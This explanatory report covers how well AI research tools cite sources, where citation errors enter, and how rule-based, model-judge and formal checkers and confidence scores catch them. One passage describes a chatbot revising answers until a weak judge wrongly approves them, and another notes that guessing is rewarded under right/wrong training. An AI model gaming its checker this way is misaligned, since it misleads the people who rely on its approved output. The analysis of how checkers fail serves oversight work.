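Retrieval has reduced hallucination in legal research software, but by much less than sellers advertised. In 2023, they advertised it as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such products. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The products have changed since, so these figures are out of date.

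*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to compare each statement with its cited sources. The study put 800 common medical questions to seven models and obtained about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who checked independently confirmed the results. In an earlier version of the study, the checking model's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another, according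 to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

The two figures for GPT-4o together suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If they occurred at random, an answer with five statements would be free of them only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers were free of them. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to distrust the rest of it.

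Later audits examined newer systems, including "deep research" products, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. The audits' results differ widely, mainly because they tested different things. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

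The easiest thing to test is whether a cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But most of the deep research addresses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's system invented only 3.5%, so the higher combined rate is weak evidence against deep research in general.

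Invented links are a largely solvable problem. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. Another 10% to 20% of the addresses remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents had attached to answers on biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% led nowhere, but the share of working citations that led to a paper that did not support the claim was 15.9% with one language model as the judge and 10.6% with another. One agent wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine had remained at about 91%, which was roughly right, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines.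 PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a wrong number will usually still lead to a real paper.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether cited links worked, whether the pages were on topic, and whether they supported the claims. They asked 14 models with web search to write reports on research questions, and their program fetched each cited page and compared it with the sentences that cited it. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 48% of cases. Among the commercial models, support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

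These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they counted a sentence as unsupported if the judge, again a language model, was uncertain. This affects their comparison of different amounts of searching less, because they judged every report by the same rules. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools at most twice, the sources supported 79% of its cited facts. The share fell to 46% with a limit of ten uses and to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 80%, 74% and 58%. The links and the relevance of the sources remained good throughout. So a user who asks for a more thorough search may get a report with more citations, each less likely to support the claim it is attached to.

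### Where the errors enter

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, one model searches and summarises, another writes notes, and a third assembles the report. The paper compares each model's output with the material it received and distinguishes four kinds of mistake: a statement that the material did not support, one that relied on uncited material, one that had lost its citation, and one that cited only some of the sources it needed.

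Mistakes were rarer when a model worked on one document at a time. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracted passages were faulty, compared with 62% of the sentences in summaries of several documents. In the other two systems, 0.9% and 14.9% of the sentences in single-document summaries had mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the systems use different models, and the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. But the judge's errors can't easily explain the gap between 3.8% and 62% within one system.

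This is a reason for the assessor to have the assistant process one report at a time. If the rates carried over to her task, which is uncertain, she could expect 9 wrong values in 1,000 at the lower rate for single-document summaries and about 149 at the higher one. The general figures for deep research are a poor guide here because those systems combine many web pages, while her assistant extracts one number from a known report.

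A model that combines sources can make a subtler error, where every citation gives some support to a conclusion that is still too strong. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, one program gathers supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The paper treats a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On four sets of research questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

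The absolute figures deserve caution, because a program instructed to find counter-evidence will usually find some, and human authors overstate their conclusions too. The differences between systems are harder to dismiss, and how much each system read does not fully explain them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still scored among the best, although Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading full documents can help. In the toxicology case, a summary that leaves out conflicting findings might state that the studies show no liver damage below 40 milligrams and correctly cite report 730. An assessor who checked that citation would find that it supports the statement, but would not learn about the damage at 15 milligrams.

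Giving the model the original wording of its sources reduces some of these errors. Hirsch and colleagues gave raw passages, rather than another model's notes, to the model that assembles the report, and told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose by 5%, with no loss in report quality.

### Linking each claim to an exact passage

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in an AI-written report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that a log of the system's actions is no substitute. Engineers can require the model to return each claim with a word-for-word quotation and its location. An ordinary program then searches the document for the quotation and rejects the claim if the words are not there. This check is deterministic and takes little compute. Some vendors now offer part of it ready-made. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic service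 that returns each citation with the exact position of the cited characters in the source.

Another strict design lets the model cite only items on a closed list. Park, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology*, used it to interpret microscope images of human cells under weak radiation. They measured the cells at five dose rates over nine weeks. For each of the 45 combinations of dose rate and week, they gave the model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a prompt containing the measured changes and retrieved evidence, such as article extracts and records of genes whose disruption changes cells in a similar way. Every item had an identifier. The model had to propose biological explanations and cite at least one measurement and one retrieved item for each. A program accepted an explanation only if every identifier it cited was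 in the prompt.

None of the model's 136 proposed explanations cited an invalid identifier. This was close to guaranteed, because the program made the model try again, up to three times, whenever a citation failed the check. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the model invented an identifier on its first attempt. This hardly matters to users, because the design is meant to stop such citations from reaching them.

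*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a reference database can still corrupt a record while copying it. It helps to have the model supply only an identifier and let a program fetch the author, title and page from the database unchanged.

A closed list cannot prevent wrong readings, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the model attributed the changes in the cells to senescence, a state in which cells stop dividing and grow large. All its citations were valid. The explanation also did well on a second check against the measured changes, in which seven of the eight listed features counted as typical of senescence. Park and colleagues expect senescence to increase the contrast in a cell's texture, but here it had fallen slightly. The published scores imply that contrast still counted as one of the seven matches, because the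 formula checks only whether a feature is on the list for senescence, not whether it rose or fell. Senescence may still be the right explanation, but neither check would have detected a change in the wrong direction.

An exact quotation can mislead in the same way. If the assistant returns 50 for report 412 and quotes the cell containing "50" in table 6, the program will find the cell and accept the value. The assessor can catch the mistake only if the source span includes the column heading, which shows that 50 is a concentration in feed. A useful source span for a table therefore includes the headings, units and any footnotes as well as the cell. Whether a program can judge that such a passage supports the claim is a separate problem.

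None of these designs can correct a biased corpus. Park and colleagues note that gaps and biases in their reference library could shape the explanations the model proposed. In the toxicology case, suppose the authority's 1,000 reports all come from manufacturers, and a university study that found harm at 3 milligrams is missing. Every identifier would be valid and every quotation exact, but the proposed limit would still be based on a dose above one that harmed animals. Somebody would have to search outside the corpus to find that study. The authority should also publish the list of reports it used, so the university's toxicologists can notice that theirs is missing.

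## Can claims be checked automatically?

A word search can confirm that "50" appears in table 6 of report 412, but not that 50 is the dose. To catch mistakes such as citing the wrong number as the dose, engineers add a checker, a program or second model that tests each claim before a person relies on it. A checker may apply fixed rules, ask a language model whether the source supports the claim, or translate the claim into logic and prove that it follows from stated rules. A proof gives the strongest assurance but works for the fewest claims.

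### Fixed rules

The simplest checkers are ordinary programs that handle questions with exact answers. They can look up whether an identifier belongs to a real document, recompute a percentage from its counts, or test whether a value has the right unit and lies in a plausible range.

A rule that accepts any dose between 0.01 and 1,000 milligrams would pass the wrong value for report 412, but two stricter rules would not. The highest harmless dose in a study must be lower than the lowest harmful one, and the report describes liver damage at 15 milligrams, so 50 cannot be right. A program can also recompute the dose from the concentration in the feed:

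dose = concentration in feed × feed eaten per day / body weight

If the rats weighed 0.2 kilograms and ate 0.02 kilograms of feed a day, a feed concentration of 50 milligrams per kilogram gives a daily dose of 50 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

Both rules depend on the assistant extracting other numbers correctly. If a report doesn't state how much the rats ate, the program should mark the value as unchecked, not as passed. Somebody also has to think of each rule in advance. No rule of this kind can decide whether "slight liver enlargement, within the normal range" counts as harm.

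### Asking a model whether the source supports the claim

Questions about wording need a language model. The checker usually first splits the answer into claims, a step called claim decomposition. It then finds a passage for each claim and asks a model, called the judge, to compare the two. The passage entails the claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Otherwise it either contradicts the claim or leaves it open.

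A judge that checks the whole sentence at once might accept "At 15 milligrams the rats had liver damage, so 5 milligrams was the highest harmless dose" because the first half is right. A passage that describes the damage at 15 milligrams entails the first half but not the second, because the rats that received 5 milligrams may have been ill too.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also cause errors. On its own, "The dose was harmless" no longer identifies the study or species, so a passage from another report may seem to support it. Splitting also removes the word "so" and the inference it expresses, which can be wrong even when both halves are true.

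How well judges agree with people depends on the task. Wu and colleagues' judge did well on medical citations, but Hirsch and colleagues' judge did less well on deep research. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested entailment directly, comparing the labels that nine models from seven families gave 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The models disagreed with that majority on 28% to 36% of the pairs. A current judge would probably do better on plain dosing tables, because a third of the pairs came from those that had divided the people most and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

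### How many errors get through

Suppose 50 of the assessor's 1,000 extracted values are wrong. A checker flags 40 of the wrong values (80%) and 95 of the 950 correct ones (10%), so she has to look up 135 values. If she corrects every error among them, 10 errors remain among the 865 values that passed. She will have removed four-fifths of the errors by rereading fewer than one in seven reports.

The result depends on the 80% figure, which may come from an unrealistic test. If the testers planted errors by changing digits at random, the checker probably found most of them easily. An assistant's own errors may be harder to catch, because a checker that runs on a similar language model may make the same mistakes.

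Suppose that in 30 of the 50 cases the assistant mistook the concentration in the feed for the dose, and that the checker reads tables the same way. The checker then flags only 3 of these 30 values, the same rate as for correct values. It still catches 16 of the other 20, or 80%.

| | Checker does not share the assistant's mistakes | Checker shares 30 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values flagged | 40 | 19 |
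| Right values flagged | 95 | 95 |
| All values flagged | 135 | 114 |
| Errors among the values passed | 10 of 865 | 31 of 886 |

Three times as many errors remain, but the assessor sees fewer flags and may conclude that the assistant has done well. To find out whether it has, she has to reread a random sample of the values that passed.

### Different models, same mistakes

A checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions,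 the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would agree on wrong answers more often than chance even if they had nothing in common. A checker that agrees for this reason still fails to catch the error. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

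The researchers also used one model as a judge of the others, treating its answers as correct. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance and 1 that they always coincide. Both Hossain and colleagues and Kohli convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

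effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average error correlation. The three recent models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Kohli's nine, with a correlation of 0.39, count as about 2.2. The number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

The majority vote of Kohli's nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test.

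The assessor can estimate what a second checker would add. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors, both miss

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and no correlation between the checkers' misses, both checkers miss 4% of the errors, so 2 of the 50 remain. At a correlation of 0.56, both miss 13%, which leaves 6 or 7. The correlation for dose extraction could be higher or lower, since Hossain and colleagues measured theirs on a different task.

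Combining strong and weak models makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent models to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel did better than those three.

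Adding a different kind of evidence, such as the recomputed dose, is a better way to get independence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studies this approach and describes an existing system that runs a formal check whenever five models split three to two. This saves computing time, but it cannot correct an error that all five models make.

### Proving that an answer follows from the rules

When written rules govern a question, software can test an answer against those rules as well as judge whether it is plausible. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy, such as its refund rules, and the service tests a chatbot's answers against it.

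*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. A language model translates the policy into variables, such as whether it is low season, and logical rules that connect them. The customer's staff can inspect and correct these rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations differ in meaning, the service by default reports an ambiguity. Otherwise it runs a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. The solver looks for a case in which the policy and the premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion is proved.

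An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. The chatbot tells a pensioner with $35.40 that she can't visit in low season. The solver found that she can if she uses credits, which bring her total to $35.34 even though she loses part of the discount. Without credits, she would pay $35.75, which is $37.50 less 40%, plus the fee and tax. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

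### An accuracy of 99%

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its automated reasoning checks in its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A later AWS notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), repeats the figure as accuracy "in detecting correct responses". An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, published a test in which the service classified 42.4% of answers correctly.

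The paper does contain a figure above 99%, which An and colleagues call soundness. It is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They tested 563 answers three times each, with rules that nobody had corrected by hand. About two-thirds of the answers were right. This table compares the service with some of the alternatives they tested:

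| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 42.4% |
| Three language-model votes, all in favour | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% | 83.8% |
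| MiniCheck, which splits answers into claims | 84.4% | 34.9% | 17.0% | 78.0% |

An and colleagues argue that wrongful approvals do far more harm than wrongful rejections in regulated work, because staff can handle whatever the service doesn't approve. Their service made 10 wrongful approvals in 1,689 decisions, while the panel requiring three unanimous votes made 30. The argument is reasonable, but staff would have to handle the 89% of answers that the service didn't approve. Someone who relies on an approval also gets little extra protection, since 5.6% of the service's approvals were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the panel's.

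Correcting the rules by hand helps. After several person-hours of work on one airline's refund policy, the service approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and no longer approved any of the 18 wrong answers in the test. With only 18 wrong answers, though, a checker that approves 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of them about one time in twenty.

Developers can also return the checker's objections to the chatbot and let it revise its answer. This makes a weak checker dangerous, because the chatbot may keep revising until the checker wrongly accepts an answer. In one experiment, a single language model acting as judge had approved 99.8% of the answers after ten rounds, including answers to all 14 questions that the source document could not answer. The formal checker approved an answer to only one of those 14 questions.

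### What the proof leaves out

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from the formal rules and premises. It doesn't show that the rules match the written regulation or that the premises are true. Suppose the authority's rule caps the exposure limit at the lowest harmless dose divided by 100. If the assistant has misread report 412, a solver will correctly prove that the mistaken limit of 0.2 complies.

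AWS gives a similar warning in its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, with the example of a school policy that allows late homework with a doctor's note. If the formal version of the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve a student who says that her note is fake.

Sometimes the regulation has no single correct translation. The airline's policy said that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it was unclear whether this included people who took the flight anyway, and only the airline can settle that. The policy also stated a general rule in one place and the exceptions in another, and the automatic translation treated them as contradictory.

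In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe a way to find such ambiguities. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic several times, then used a solver to test whether the versions were equivalent. The versions differed for 12 requirements. For one temperature range, for example, they differed on whether exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C were allowed. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements more precisely, all the versions of each requirement were equivalent.

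Agreement between repeated translations is weaker evidence than it looks, because one model may misread a sentence the same way every time. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, and they tried it on two Texas statutes. A model translates the rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compares the two formal versions. All 64 dialysis requirements passed when Hall and Eiers applied this test. But the test can miss a mistake in the first translation. If that translation turns "at least five hours" into "more than five hours", an accurate translation back into English will repeat the mistake, and the two formal versions will match. Somebody who knows the regulation still has to check the formal rules against the original text.

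A high score from a formal checker can hide the same problem. Hall and Eiers had a model answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, and told the model about any case in which an answer broke a rule. The share of verified answers rose from 55.4% to 98.5%. The same solver supplied the corrections and scored the answers, so the score would not reveal a mistranslated requirement. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies similar methods to computer programs, warns against treating its results as end-to-end verification, because not all of the translations have been proved correct.

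### Machine-checked mathematics

Formal checking works best in mathematics, where definitions are exact and theorems don't depend on measurements. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore concentrate on the definitions and the statements of the theorems instead of checking the reasoning in the 249-page manuscript.

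OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned of possible problems in the others, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

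Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but it would accept a valid proof of a theorem with an extra hypothesis that makes the problem easier. So mathematicians still have to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to represent.

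## How well does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A Lean proof can't establish that report 412 gives 5 milligrams, but a system can attach a confidence score to claims like this so that the assessor can decide how carefully to check each value. The score is useful only if someone has measured how it relates to accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers collect answers that they have already marked right or wrong and sort them into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

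ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

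The result can depend on the choice of bins. If 80 of the answers at 60% had been right, both bins would be off by 0.20, and the ECE would be 0.20. But with a single bin for all 200 answers, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so the ECE would be 0.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

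The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the original example, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, and the average over all 200 answers is 0.245. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25.

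### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Now suppose the system reports its average accuracy, 65%, as its confidence in each of the 200 answers. Its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score improves to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, but nobody could use the identical confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores with no information give 0.5.

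| Scores reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the operator has relabelled the answers given 90% confidence as 70%, because only 70% of them are right. This recalibration is easy once somebody has marked enough answers as right or wrong. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix, because relabelling cannot separate answers that received the same score.

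### Where confidence scores come from

The confidence scores that need the least extra computation use the token probabilities the model already produces. These measure how likely a particular wording is, so the probability of one answer is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The product of the token probabilities also shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability below 1%, however accurate it is. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) found that a method based on such products gave scores near zero for all long answers.

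Token probabilities detect errors better on some tasks than on others. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that they barely separated hallucinated from supported responses on two test sets, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.72 for the average probability of the answer's tokens on questions with short answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36, though, so the averages were useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, but not as percentages.

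An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number reflects what tends to follow such an answer given the model's training. Müller and colleagues found that models used a small set of mostly high numbers. In ordinary post-trained models, these numbers did not correlate with accuracy. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), preventing models from using certain word sequences in their reasoning improved calibration.

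A third method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the same answer as the confidence score. This measures how much the answer depends on random sampling. Müller and colleagues tested four methods on long scientific answers, analysing 685,000 responses from up to 20 models whose weights are public, and only this method was well calibrated. Its main drawback is that ten runs need roughly ten times the computing.

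The last source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that an early probe by Azaria and Mitchell did this more accurately than output probabilities. A probe detects whatever distinguished the errors in its training examples, which may not be the same for other errors. *PARALLAX* compared seven probing methods across several test sets, and five performed close to chance. One of the other two, DRIFT, had an average AUROC of 0.88 on one test set but 0.73 on another. Probes also need access to activations, which customers of commercial models often lack.

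### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers fails when a model phrases the same answer in different ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their method first samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which a language model or a specialised program judges. "5 mg/kg" and "five milligrams per kilogram" would end up together. The last step computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

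entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

where *p* is the share of the answers in each group. This is the simpler version, which needs only the answers. The standard version also uses token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose the assistant answers the question about report 412 ten times and returns 50 seven times, 5 twice and 500 once. The entropy is

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80 nats

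A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give an entropy of 2.30 nats. The most common answer is wrong, but the entropy of 0.80 nats would give the assessor a reason to check the report.

Semantic entropy can't detect a consistent error. If the assistant mistakes the feed concentration for the dose every time, it returns 50 in all ten runs. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

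Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording and 0.687 for a probe. The models were Llama 2 and others of its generation, so the result gives little information about how many of a current model's errors are arbitrary.

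The grouping can also be wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Regenerating a sentence of a biography doesn't work, because the new sentence may describe the person's family instead of her job, which would show uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about the facts.

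### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model's calibration got worse in post-training. Müller and colleagues, who recount this finding, repeated the experiment with models from five developers, using the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it was right. Recalibration cannot help in such cases, because the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ECE can hide this problem because it is low when a model's scores all cluster around its average accuracy, as it was for the system that always reports 65%.

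The effect is not inevitable, and Mistral's ordinary models did not show it. Among models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 went through several options and kept the probabilities spread out, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training, but they couldn't test this because the developers don't disclose the details.

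One plausible cause is the reward. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the same way as ordinary test grading. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it then comes to *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. The model also gains by finding a better answer, since one with an 80% chance earns 0.64.

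Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would cause a similar problem because its penalties have no upper limit. A calibrated answer with a 30% chance of being right would then receive −0.31 on average, less than the 0 a deliberately wrong answer would receive at 0% confidence.

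Damani and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% right, with ECE 0.37 and AUROC 0.50, which is consistent with reporting nearly 100% confidence every time. With the Brier term, accuracy was almost the same at 62.1%, but ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69.

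The trained model's confidence scores are nearly right on average, with an ECE of 0.03, but only moderately good at identifying the wrong answers. Its Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better, and reporting 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the Brier term in the reward. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number only reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

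According to later work, this kind of training sometimes stalls because a model that starts out giving only a few high confidence scores rarely reports a low one, so it seldom learns that low scores can be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model first, with confidence targets based on how often its repeated answers are right. This improved both calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks.

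### How well calibrated are recent models?

Models generally report too much confidence, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan they had published in advance. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. On the easier sets, most models reported too little confidence.

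To vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also had to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the real chance from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Overall, reasoning models did much better than chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

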